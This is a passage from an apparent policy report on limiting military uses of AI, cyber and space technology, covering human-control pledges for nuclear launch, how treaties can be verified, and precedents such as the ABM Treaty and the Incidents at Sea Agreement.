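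- **Testing.** States would exchange methods for evaluating AI models, as Bessent proposed for advanced models in general.
- **Bans on specified functions.** States would keep automatic systems out of listed tasks, such as authenticating or sending a launch order.
- **Firebreaks.** Command systems would automatically block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on how to do this.
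- **Slower postures.** States would move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, as the association also proposes.

The United States already seeks to confirm a missile attack with two kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radars. A rule could keep the two readings independent by requiring a separate program for each, developed by different teams from different data. This would cost more, but a state would benefit from adopting the rule even if its rivals did not.

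Tests of AI models for nuclear use would need to cover more than a company checks before releasing a model. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use far more often when it faced a deadline, so a test without one could have missed the problem. States could agree to include deadlines, false alarms and tampered data in their tests without revealing the results.

A ban on AI in listed functions is clearer than a general promise of human control, but its effect depends on how it defines AI. RSIS uses the term for systems trained on large datasets, not those that follow pre-programmed rules. Under that definition, a ban on AI in launch orders would not cover a Dead Hand built from ordinary sensors and fixed rules. A ban on any automatic system would avoid this loophole, but it would have to exempt the routine electronics that carry a human order to a missile.

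A firebreak might stop planning software from recommending a conventional strike on a command post that also serves nuclear forces. But the software would need a list of sites to avoid, and only the enemy knows them all. Sharing that list would protect the enemy's sites only if the other side kept its promise not to strike them, and a side that broke its promise could use the list to choose targets.

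Slower postures would help with nearly every weakness of AI advice, because people would have time to question it. A state with many submarines at sea loses little by waiting, so the United States is better placed to offer a slower posture than a country with few survivable weapons. The association would also like states to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, but that would restrict when they may use the weapons, whether or not AI is involved.

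### Promises that cost nothing

Sceptics can object that the pledges change little, because few leaders want to automate a nuclear launch. A government that had secretly automated its launch procedure could also sign as easily as one that had not.

Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has automated launches. If honest and dishonest governments are equally likely to pledge to keep humans in control, hearing the pledge leaves the estimate at 10%. Now suppose the state asks its rival for a detailed briefing on its launch procedures. Suppose also that 80% of honest governments would agree but only 40% of dishonest ones, because a false account is hard to keep consistent with what foreign intelligence already knows. If the rival agrees, the estimate falls to about 5%. If it refuses, the estimate rises to 25%. These percentages are invented, but they show why operational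 detail is more reassuring than a general promise. One drawback is that a state like China, which treats secrecy as part of its deterrent, might refuse for that reason alone and appear to be hiding automated launches.

The pledge requires some states to give up more than others. It rules out a way of making retaliation certain after an attack on the leadership, which matters more to Russia than to the United States. It also rules out the automated threats that Schwartz and Horowitz tested, which made British MPs less willing to defy Russia. Russia's silence is consistent with reluctance to give up these options, although its stated objection to the resolution concerned the forum.

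Supporters reply that even a promise that requires states to give up nothing sets a standard and gives diplomats something to build on. RSIS credits resolution 80/23 with creating a reference point and a platform for later talks on human control. A public pledge can also help at home, because an officer who opposes an automated system can point out that the president has promised not to build one.

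The record since 2024 only partly supports this reply. Both governments still endorse human control in some form, even after a change of American president. But the wording has become less specific about nuclear weapons, and none of the nuclear-armed states supported the text that would have had them explain their practice. The new US–China dialogue might supply the missing detail, but its leading figures so far have been a treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for the economy, neither of whom runs nuclear forces.

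Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could restate the 2024 sentence on human control there, including the words "nuclear weapons", in a text that both governments publish.

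## When states accept limits, and how limits could be checked

The pledges of human control included no way to verify them. Adding one would be difficult, because the access that lets a government check another's pledge may also help it attack that country.

### Why arms control is rare

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why rivals so seldom agree to spend less, when a deal could give both the same result at lower cost. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation, but it is incomplete because a government could remove that fear by letting its rival's inspectors go wherever they liked.

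In Coe and Vaynman's explanation, inspectors see more than the weapons they came to check. An inspector looking for banned missiles at a base also learns where its radars and weak points are. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

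Their model gives the first requirement a precise form. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state will keep to a limit if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the rival can offer for compliance, G is the gain from having the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is a cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

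With invented values of 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, the rival must be able to detect a secret programme one time in three if the programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, and seven times in eight if that chance is 20%.

A missile silo meets both requirements easily. It takes a long time to build, so λ is low, and a satellite can photograph the work without the owner's help, so τ is high. The photographs add little to the danger, because a silo can't move. Counting the warheads inside requires a visit, but New START let inspectors check one missile at a time, so they learned little about how to destroy the others.

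Two states might let their warning software identify missiles but forbid it to recommend a response. Satellites can't observe the program, so τ is close to zero without the owner's help. The owner could add the forbidden feature in an overnight update, so λ is high. Inspectors would have to read and test the code, and they would learn which signals it classifies as missiles and which it ignores. An attacker could use that knowledge to disguise a launch or fake one.

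Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing else of military value. But they assume that the monitoring side can react before a short burst of cheating is likely to succeed, which is less plausible for software that can change overnight.

### Evidence from Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the Special Security Office, which protected him as well as concealing the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

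Between the world wars, the great powers capped their large warships, which spies and newspapers could count, but never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft. Such limits would have required inspections, and British ministers feared that inspectors would see what one minister called "the bareness of the cupboard", meaning how low the country's military stocks had fallen.

During talks on the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later concluded that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. A sensor at a missile factory showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Inspectors also had a radiation detector that could tell the banned SS-20 from the similar-looking SS-25 by the neutrons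 it emitted, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

These records are good evidence that officials worry about what inspectors will see, but weaker evidence that this worry usually decides the outcome, since a government that doesn't want a limit can always cite security as a reason. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and that they don't seem to be today. New START supports this view, since it expired without a successor even though Washington and Moscow had accepted its inspections.

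### Dual-use technology and the "dead zone"

Nearly every military technology has some civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features determine how much this hinders arms control. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which depends on how the technology looks, how it is made and deployed, and how quickly its owner could convert it. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy, because inspecting a widely used technology exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

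| | Few uses | Built into many things |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits possible with few or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| Military use hard to tell apart | Limits possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear material, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone, and the only agreement among them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Spacecraft moved into the dead zone over time. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what they were for. By the 1980s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite could repair or sabotage it, and satellites served both armies and shipping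 companies. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The two studies differ on why the superpowers were able to limit missiles in 1972 after a proposed freeze failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because missiles had moved into silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. If the second explanation is right, better sensors help little when there is no visible difference to detect.

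Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because its military purpose may be visible only in its code and because it is spreading through both the armed forces and the economy. This is an extrapolation from their data, which cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not components or supporting technologies such as code-breaking. The quantum entries below are also interpretations and are not part of their study.

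| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Very hard, since a bank and a warning centre can use the same model | High and rising | Cyber weapons |
| Quantum computing | Hard, since one machine can break codes or simulate molecules | Low so far | Nuclear energy |
| Quantum sensing | Hard for the sensor, easier for a fleet of aircraft carrying it over the ocean | Low so far | Early satellites |

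*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) agrees that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but gives limits on developing superintelligence a better chance. States could reduce what inspectors learn about their military AI by keeping the computers that run it separate from those that train superintelligent systems.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states in the dead zone limit behaviour instead of capabilities. But a government can then respond only after a violation. This might be tolerable for a rule against following submarines, since a navy that detects a pursuer can protest. Responding afterwards is no use for a ban on automated launch, because the first visible violation could be a nuclear attack.

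### Why states wait

The best time to limit a technology may be before it spreads, but governments seldom act then. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, blames secrecy, and has since called the problem an "opacity trap". A country with a lead keeps its work secret so that others can't copy it. Its rivals keep their work secret too, which hides how close they are. By the time the leading country learns that they have nearly caught up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service.

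In an invented example, a technology is worth 10 to a country that alone has it, −5 if its rival has it too, and 0 if both give it up. The leader should prefer a ban once it thinks the rival has more than a two-in-three chance of catching up. If secrecy keeps its estimate at one in three, it will keep developing the technology, even if the true chance is 90% and a ban would serve it better. Canfil concludes that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted governments that expect to lose their lead soon.

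He supports this with a formal model, original data on such agreements since 1850, and the little-known cases of weather weapons and deep-sea missile launch systems. An earlier version of the research, outlined in the Belfer Center's *Controlling Tomorrow*, used material from seven archives to study four Cold War cases. It found that early bans were more common than even supporters of arms control had suggested, and that states sometimes agreed to them without being able to verify them. A government that sees little use for a weapon may give it up even if a rival might cheat.

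The trap is weaker for commercial AI than for military uses, because companies sell their models and rivals can test them, while governments hide military uses. For quantum technology, Canfil's argument and Vaynman and Volpe's together suggest that inspections would expose the least while there are few machines, but that is also when the leading country has the most reason to think its lead will last.

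### Does AI move too fast for treaties?

Negotiations can take years, and the technology may change before they end. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which evolved over decades. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write that leading AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

Perry World House replies that armed forces absorb AI much more slowly than companies improve it. It adds that AI's commercial origins can help negotiators, because companies' testing standards are partly public and so easier to cite in an agreement than a secret military programme.

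This reply is convincing for nuclear command but much less so for cyberattack. An air force whose missile maintenance records are scattered across 60 systems won't rebuild its launch procedures with every new AI model. But in 2026, AI models progressed within months from breaking into a small, weakly defended test network to breaking into a hardened one, and an attacker can use such a model without changing how its own missile crews work.

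The wording of a limit also affects how long it stays useful. A rule that a person must send every launch order won't go out of date, whereas a cap on an AI model's size or test score may soon do so. Péczeli (2024) likewise thinks arms control can manage competition in new technologies but not limit their development. For details that change, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) favours voluntary measures, which can start small and are easier for governments to revise than a treaty.

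### Six ways to check a limit on software

Some writers want an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure nuclear material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that such a body would lack what makes the IAEA work, because nobody can physically count AI capabilities. Fujimoto and Benz add that researchers can't yet read a neural network's inner workings well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

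These objections apply to certifying what an AI system can do. To verify a restraint on adoption, states often have to answer an easier question, such as whether a program is connected to a launch system. They could try to answer it in six ways.

| Method | What it shows | What it reveals | How to evade it | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a government says its systems do | Only what it chooses | Lie or omit | Long used for weapons |
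| Demonstrations | That a system works as described that day | Equipment and timing | Show a special version | Familiar from military exercises |
| Inspection of procedures and staffing | Which people and switches are in place | Layout, routines, weak points | Hide a bypass | Mature for missiles, not for command software |
| Tests on agreed scenarios | How a program responds to chosen inputs | Its errors and blind spots | Replace the program afterwards | Common within companies, not between rivals |
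| Records of computing use | Large computing jobs | Scale and timing of military work | Use unregistered chips | Early |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | What a chip has run or may run | Only agreed facts, if the design works | Tamper with chips or use others | Proposed; some components exist |

**Declarations** are more believable when many people could expose a lie. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon deny AI-derived weapons programmes "waived" status, which lets it tell only a few members of Congress about a programme. But announcing this policy could also lead rivals to think such weapons are coming, and so speed up the race or even provoke a preventive attack.

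Demonstrations and inspections of procedures can confirm that an officer and a switch exist. It is harder to establish whether the officer exercises any judgement. Records of drills would help, especially drills in which the software gave bad advice. If officers approved every recommendation, including the bad ones, they would not be acting as a real check on the software.

**Tests** need a very large number of trials to show that a risk is very small. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states replace general promises of human oversight with a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk is less than one in a million a year would therefore take about three million simulated years without an accident. The simulation would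 also have to include faults that nobody had thought of.

Inspectors would also need to know that the program they tested is the one in use. They could check this without reading the code by comparing hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from the code that change if the code is altered. However, a dishonest owner could rig the computer to report the expected hash while running a different program.

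**Records of computing use** are suited to checking limits on training large models or on analysing vast numbers of satellite images. They would not reveal an automated launch system, which needs very little computing power. The Soviet Union built one such system, Perimeter, in the 1980s.

**Hardware-enabled guarantees** would build the check into the chip. In *Part III* of a series on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a second processor, attached to an AI chip, that would generate verifiable statements about what the chip has done or will do. A sealed enclosure would disable the device if anyone tampered with it.

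Rivals would first have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One remedy is for each bloc to build its own processor and for the device to lock whenever their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips, which works best against large-scale cheating. If they sampled one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if there were ten. A state could still run forbidden software on chips made without the device, so the scheme would also need a registry of chips and factories.

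### Checking a ban on automated launch

Two nuclear-armed states might agree that no launch order may be sent, and no missile may be launched, unless a person acts at that moment. The timing requirement would rule out a system that a leader switches on in advance. The table shows how inspectors might check each part of the agreement.

| Part of the ban | Possible check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
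| A crew must act to launch each missile | Visits to randomly chosen launch posts | Posts not visited, and bypasses not recognised |
| An officer must send each order | Demonstration in a training copy of the command post | That the real post works the same way |
| Warning software can't send an order | Inspection of the links between the systems | That no other link exists |
| No hidden backup exists | Foreign intelligence | Almost everything |
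| People use their own judgement | Staffing records and drill results | How they would act in a real attack |

The first part is the easiest to check. Say a country has 100 launch posts and has secretly installed a bypass at ten. Inspectors who visit ten posts at random have a 67% chance of reaching at least one with a bypass. If they recognise a bypass only 30% of the time, their chance of catching the violation falls to about 27%.

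In the previous section's example, a state saw a 10% chance that its rival had automated launches, and a detailed briefing lowered that to about 5%. Ten visits that found nothing wrong would lower it further, to about 4%, if bypasses at launch posts were the only way to cheat. But the visits would not detect a central computer that sends valid orders to honest crews, who would obey without knowing that no person had given the orders.

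Checking the central command post would close part of that gap, but it would pose a greater security risk. If Russia proved that retaliation depended on a few officers in one bunker, it would also show an attacker whom to kill first. Checking launch posts reveals less, because an attacker already has to deal with the missiles they control. States are therefore more likely to accept checks on launch crews than on the central command post, even though automation is the greater worry there. A training copy of the command post, away from the real one, might be an acceptable compromise.

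### How AI could help verify nuclear limits

AI may help more in checking ordinary arms limits than existing methods do in checking limits on AI. A program could compare satellite images with a rival's declared numbers of silos, submarines and bombers, and flag new construction for analysts. This would be especially useful where inspectors have no access, as in Russia today. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it would raise τ without on-site inspections.

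*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines how new technologies affect states' ability to monitor agreements. The same technologies can also aid spying. For example, software that counts mobile launchers for a treaty can also help to target them. A treaty count can be weeks old, but an attacker needs positions within minutes, so an outside body trusted by both sides could process the images and release only delayed totals. Either state could still analyse images from its own satellites in real time.

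False alarms would be a problem too. A program that checked 2,000 sites every week and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms a year. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. Human analysts would have to investigate each alarm before their government accused anyone of cheating.

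## Proposed restraints on surveillance, cyber operations and future weapons

Keeping people in charge of every launch order would not stop a state from tracking its rival's submarines, breaking into its command networks or filling low orbit with interceptors. Analysts have also proposed restraints on these activities. Some would govern how forces behave, while others would cap the equipment a technology depends on or cover weapons not yet built. States could also trade restraint in technology for restraint in warheads, or share more information.

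### Limit the technology or manage the competition?

Péczeli, of the Livermore laboratory, argues in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (2024) that arms control should allow competition in new technologies and restrain only their most destabilising uses. She expects the great powers to keep adding AI, cyber tools and space systems to their forces, and thinks they are unlikely to accept blanket bans on anything with civilian uses. She would reserve treaties for things states can count, such as hypersonic weapons, and use political commitments, notifications and export controls for most of the rest. Governments can agree on informal commitments more quickly but can drop them more easily.

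Ford (2020), then a senior arms control official at the US State Department, doubted that bans could work in fast-moving fields such as cyberspace. He expected any definition of what was banned to cover too much, too little or both, and thought that even with a good definition, compliance would be largely impossible to verify. He also thought China wanted new military technology so that it could displace the United States, much as industrial Britain had once overpowered Qing China. A government with that aim has little reason to accept a limit that preserves the existing balance. Ford still supported nuclear treaties, but for new technologies he preferred norms of responsible behaviour, penalties for breaking them, and joint efforts by democracies to keep sensitive technology from China.

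Ford's point about definitions is a strong argument against banning whole technologies. A ban on AI for hunting submarines might cover a fishing fleet's sonar software but miss a general-purpose program that a navy could adapt within weeks. His point is much weaker against a rule on how close one satellite may come to another, because that rule doesn't require defining a technology. His view of China's aims would count equally against the nuclear treaties he supports, so his position depends mainly on verification. Like any export control, keeping technology from China would restrain only one side.

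In *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020), Klare treats binding limits as the last step in a sequence that starts with research and unofficial meetings of experts and continues through official talks, unilateral steps and non-binding agreements. His priorities for binding limits are bans on attacking another state's nuclear command systems and on sending swarms of autonomous weapons against its submarines and mobile missiles. Governments have made little progress through this sequence. American and Russian officials began a new round of stability talks in 2021 but met only three times before Russia invaded Ukraine.

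Another way to choose a restraint is to find the stage at which a technology is hardest to obtain or use. *Shifting sands of strategic stability* (Van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs, 2022), written for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), rates ten technologies at four stages and lists possible measures for each. The table shows five of the technologies.

| | Production | Proliferation | Deployment | Use | Examples of measures |
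|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Separate early warning from command; lower alert levels for AI-enabled weapons |
| Remote sensing | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Export controls; more resilient targets |
| Offensive cyber | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Notification procedures; rules for specialists who work for foreign governments |
| Missile defence | Low | Low | Low | High | Use as a bargaining chip; separate regional from strategic defences |
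| Command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces | High | Medium | High | High | Hotlines; pledges not to target them |

The ratings measure how easy each stage is, not how promising a restraint would be. Missile defence is hard to build, obtain and deploy, so an agreement would need few signatories. Offensive cyber tools spread easily, so a deal among three governments would leave many others free to use them. Some ratings are dated because AI models broke into AISI's hardened test network in 2026 for a few hundred dollars per run.

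Van Hooft and colleagues think numerical caps are poorly suited to most new technologies, because software can't be counted and a world with several nuclear rivalries needs different limits for different pairs of states. They propose no limit on the deployment of remote sensing, which threatens mobile missiles.

### Rules of conduct

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to stay well clear of ships they were watching and banned mock attacks on them. It also established signals and regular meetings between the two navies, but did not limit the number of ships or weapons. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the agreement outlasted the Soviet Union.

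Moscow had wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but Washington preferred to rely on captains' judgement. Russia returned to this idea in December 2021 in Article 5 of the draft security treaty it gave the United States, which proposed agreeing how closely warships and aircraft could approach each other. The draft also made much larger demands, including an end to NATO's expansion, so this proposal had no chance of being discussed separately before the invasion of Ukraine.

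The 1972 agreement worked partly because both navies faced the same danger, could see when the other broke the rules, and could comply without revealing secrets. *Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos, 2023), a report for the Arms Control Association, recommends a similar agreement for space, with standards of behaviour and regular consultations. It also suggests rules to keep drones from flying over missile silos and mobile launchers or travelling near missile submarines.

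Drone operators can't keep their drones away from **submarines** without knowing where the submarines are, but submarines rely mainly on the secrecy of their location for protection. A protected zone would avoid this problem because the navy would disclose only a large area of sea. In 1982, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made a related offer to confine both sides' missile submarines to agreed areas.

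A zone also shows a country willing to cheat where to search for submarines. By the earlier estimate, 35 drone aircraft could sweep a zone of a million square kilometres every day. The zone's owner would notice the aircraft over its protected waters, but might not notice underwater drones. A zone therefore helps most where a country's submarines already stay close to home and its navy can watch for intruders.

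This describes Russia and China better than the United States, whose submarines are safest when they can go anywhere. The US Navy would also give up the most, because it is best at tracking other countries' submarines. A Chinese zone in the South China Sea would be especially hard to accept, since several American partners claim parts of that sea.

**Cyber operations** against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the most common subject of proposed pledges. According to the Arms Control Association, American and Chinese experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment suggested a detailed version. Each state would pledge not to spy inside the other's core NC3 networks, plant disruptive software there for later use, or attack the networks in a crisis. The two states could also separate their nuclear networks from their conventional ones.

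A believable pledge would be valuable because a government that trusts its own networks has less reason to strike early. Acton accepts that other states could not verify the pledge in the usual way, but argues that they could enforce it. A state that scanned its networks continuously might detect an intrusion and respond in kind, and fear of detection and retaliation would discourage violations.

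That argument has two weaknesses. Skilled intruders may escape detection, and a response in kind means breaking into the other side's nuclear networks, which the pledge was meant to prevent. A different penalty, such as exposing the intruder's tools, would be safer.

Acton also recommends allowing only senior officials to approve cyber operations that might lead to escalation, which a country can do without an agreement. American policy moved the other way in 2018, when President Trump gave commanders advance approval for some offensive operations that had previously needed White House review. President Biden reportedly kept this policy but required the National Security Council to consider large operations. Bugos suggests another unilateral safeguard, running old and new NC3 systems side by side until the new ones have proved reliable.

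**Early-warning satellites** are better suited to a rule of conduct, because other states can see where they are. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have proposed that China, Russia and the United States keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's high-altitude satellites. A satellite closing at 100 metres a second would take almost two hours to cover that distance, giving the owner time to ask questions or move out of the way. Fewer than 200 such zones would fit around geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above a fixed point on the equator. States would therefore have to reserve the zones for their most important satellites, which would reveal to rivals which ones they value most.

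Radars and telescopes could check distances fairly well. They are worse at showing what a satellite is doing, and a distance rule would not stop jamming or lasers fired from the ground. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), a later HCSS report, recommends broader pledges not to interfere with warning and NC3 satellites, backed by verification. In its survey of experts, 85% gave space capabilities one of the top two scores for their effect on an enemy's communications, compared with 81% for cyber weapons and 42% for AI. This is a reason to start with space, but the experts were not rating the chances of limiting each technology.

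### Limits on interceptors and sensors

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the equipment that a nationwide missile defence would need. It allowed each superpower two defended sites, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptors at each. It also banned the development and testing of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. Laboratory research remained legal. The chief American negotiator explained that the ban began with field testing because the other side could observe it.

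Canavan's model shows why a low ceiling mattered. Suppose both sides in the three-warhead example, where p is 0.6, also have interceptors that protect their value targets, and each interceptor stops one warhead.

| | No interceptors | 100 each | 400 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike on value targets | 900 | 800 | 500 |
| Second strike | 438 | 338 | 38 |
| Stability index | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

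Missile defences favour the side that strikes first. A hundred interceptors make little difference between two large arsenals, but they could in principle stop every warhead of a country that had only 100 left after an attack. A new ceiling on interceptors that satisfied Russia might therefore still worry China, which has fewer warheads.

The treaty is also the closest precedent for limiting a surveillance network. Each side could build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior might guide interceptors. These radars took years to build, and satellites could see them. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty, and later dismantled the installation.

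Such a rule could work for seabed sensors, which have a fixed location, if other states could find them. It would not work for satellites in low orbit, because they can't avoid passing over many countries.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia renounced START II the next day. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as an answer to American missile defence, including the Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle and the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon.

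Péczeli thinks the United States is unlikely to accept a new numerical limit on interceptors. As an alternative, she points to a treaty proposed by Linton Brooks, a former head of the agency that makes American nuclear weapons. It would require each side to declare its planned interceptors and their locations for, say, ten years ahead, update the declaration annually and give about three years' notice of any change. Russia would then have less need to prepare for the worst case. But the declaration would not reassure Russia much if the plan included thousands of interceptors in orbit.

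### Clauses for weapons that nobody has built

The negotiators of the ABM Treaty knew that future defences might use something other than interceptor missiles. Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, covered defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. If either side created such a defence, limits on it would be subject to discussion and agreement between the two sides.

The statement became important after President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to study defences that included lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his administration announced a new reading of the treaty. Its legal argument ran as follows:

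1. Article II described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars.
2. The ban on developing and testing space-based systems therefore covered only those three things.
3. Lasers fell under Agreed Statement D alone, which required talks before deployment but did not forbid testing.

Opponents, including most of the treaty's American negotiators, replied that the word "currently" meant the list was illustrative, not complete. On their reading, the ban covered every kind of space-based defence, and Agreed Statement D applied only to new technologies at fixed sites on land. The administration insisted that its reading was correct but said it would keep to the stricter one in practice. In 1987 Congress restricted funding for tests forbidden under the stricter reading, and the Clinton administration formally adopted that reading in 1993.

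The restraint on testing survived more because Congress controlled the budget than because the clause was clear. A government without an independent legislature could have adopted the looser reading with much less resistance.

New START had a weaker clause. If one side believed that a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging, it could raise the matter in a joint commission, but it could not make the other side delay deployment while they talked. The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a new kind. In 2010 the US Senate recorded its view that the clause did not cover certain future long-range conventional weapons, while Russia wanted to settle such cases before deployment. Russia later accepted that the treaty covered Avangard, which is carried by a long-range ballistic missile, but not Poseidon.

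Bugos recommends a stronger clause in any successor treaty, to cover every nuclear or non-nuclear weapon of strategic range that enters service after the treaty takes effect. This would have covered Poseidon. It would not cover most potential uses of AI and quantum technology, because a magnetometer or image-analysis software is not a weapon and has no range. A clause based on effects could instead cover any system that can locate a rival's submarines or mobile missiles. But states would disagree about whether a system could do this, and the owner would have to reveal the system's performance to prove that it could not.

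Whether a treaty allows or bans a new system until the parties agree on it matters as much as how the treaty defines such systems. Under the stricter reading of the ABM Treaty, a state could not deploy a new kind of defence until both sides agreed on terms, whereas under New START it could deploy a new kind of weapon until both sides agreed to limit it. The ABM rule gives more protection, but a country that expects to lead in technology will resist it, because its rival could block new systems by refusing to agree.

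China and Russia have used similarly broad language for weapons in space. Their 2008 draft treaty defined such a weapon as a device in orbit, "based on any physical principle", that was made or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects. Parties would commit not to place these weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against one another's space objects. A revised draft in 2014 retained both commitments. Both drafts left verification to a possible later agreement, and neither banned developing or possessing ground-based anti-satellite missiles.

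Ford regarded such proposals as "purported solutions" that excuse or mask destabilising behaviour by the countries proposing them. China's and Russia's conduct has indeed not matched their proposals, since China destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile in 2007 and Russia did the same in 2021. But the drafts would have banned the space-based interceptors that the United States now plans. Although they would have required Washington to give up more than Moscow or Beijing, Russia and China still have the concern that prompted them.

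The United States began by restricting conduct, promising in April 2022 not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the Earth. Bugos notes that seven other countries made the same promise within months, and that more than 150 states supported a UN resolution calling on all countries to do so. China and Russia voted against it. Radars can easily detect a breach of the promise, but it does not restrict missile defence or stop a country from keeping the weapons.

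### Trading technology for warheads

Countries lead in different areas, so a limit on one technology rarely affects both sides equally. The United States leads in missile defence and advanced computer chips, while Russia and China can expand their nuclear forces faster. A trade would let each side give up something the other fears.

The most ambitious attempt took place at Reykjavik in October 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine its work on space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years. Ronald Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement. The Soviet Union later dropped this condition and signed START in 1991, but warned that it might withdraw from START if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty.

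According to *Back from the Brink?* (Péczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), Pranay Vaddi and John Warden argued in 2025 that Trump's plans for missile defence could again serve as leverage. Washington would offer to scale back the most ambitious parts in return for limits on Russian and Chinese weapons. In another proposal covered by the survey, Michael Albertson suggests short agreements with flexible ceilings, which a party could quit if China's forces or American missile defences grew too much.

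It is hard to say what a fair exchange would be. Suppose that in the earlier example with 1,000 missiles, the attacker's chance of finding each one rose from 75% to 95%. If the attacker still aimed 2.1 warheads at each missile it found, the defender would need about 3,350 missiles to have as many surviving warheads as before. A limit that kept the chance of detection at 75% would therefore be worth more than 2,000 missiles to the defender. But because the defender could not tell whether the limit was working, it would be unwise to give up even a few hundred missiles in exchange. Interceptors are better suited to a trade, because satellites can observe launch sites on the ground and radars can track objects in orbit.

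Analysts also disagree about whether to build a capability in order to bargain with it. David Cooper argues that China and Russia have no reason to negotiate until the United States adds to its forces and shows that they can't win an arms race. Kingston Reif replies that the United States has few options for a quick build-up and that its rivals would probably match it. Events since 2025 fit Reif's view slightly better, because American plans for space-based interceptors have brought joint protests from Russia and China but no negotiations. But little time has passed, and few of the interceptors exist yet. Péczeli adds that it is hard to persuade voters to pay for an advantage that the government intends to give away.

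### Confidence-building without limits

States that can't agree on limits can still warn each other about tests, exchange plans or invite observers. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. The practice survived partly because it required almost nothing of Russia and prevented a dangerous misunderstanding.

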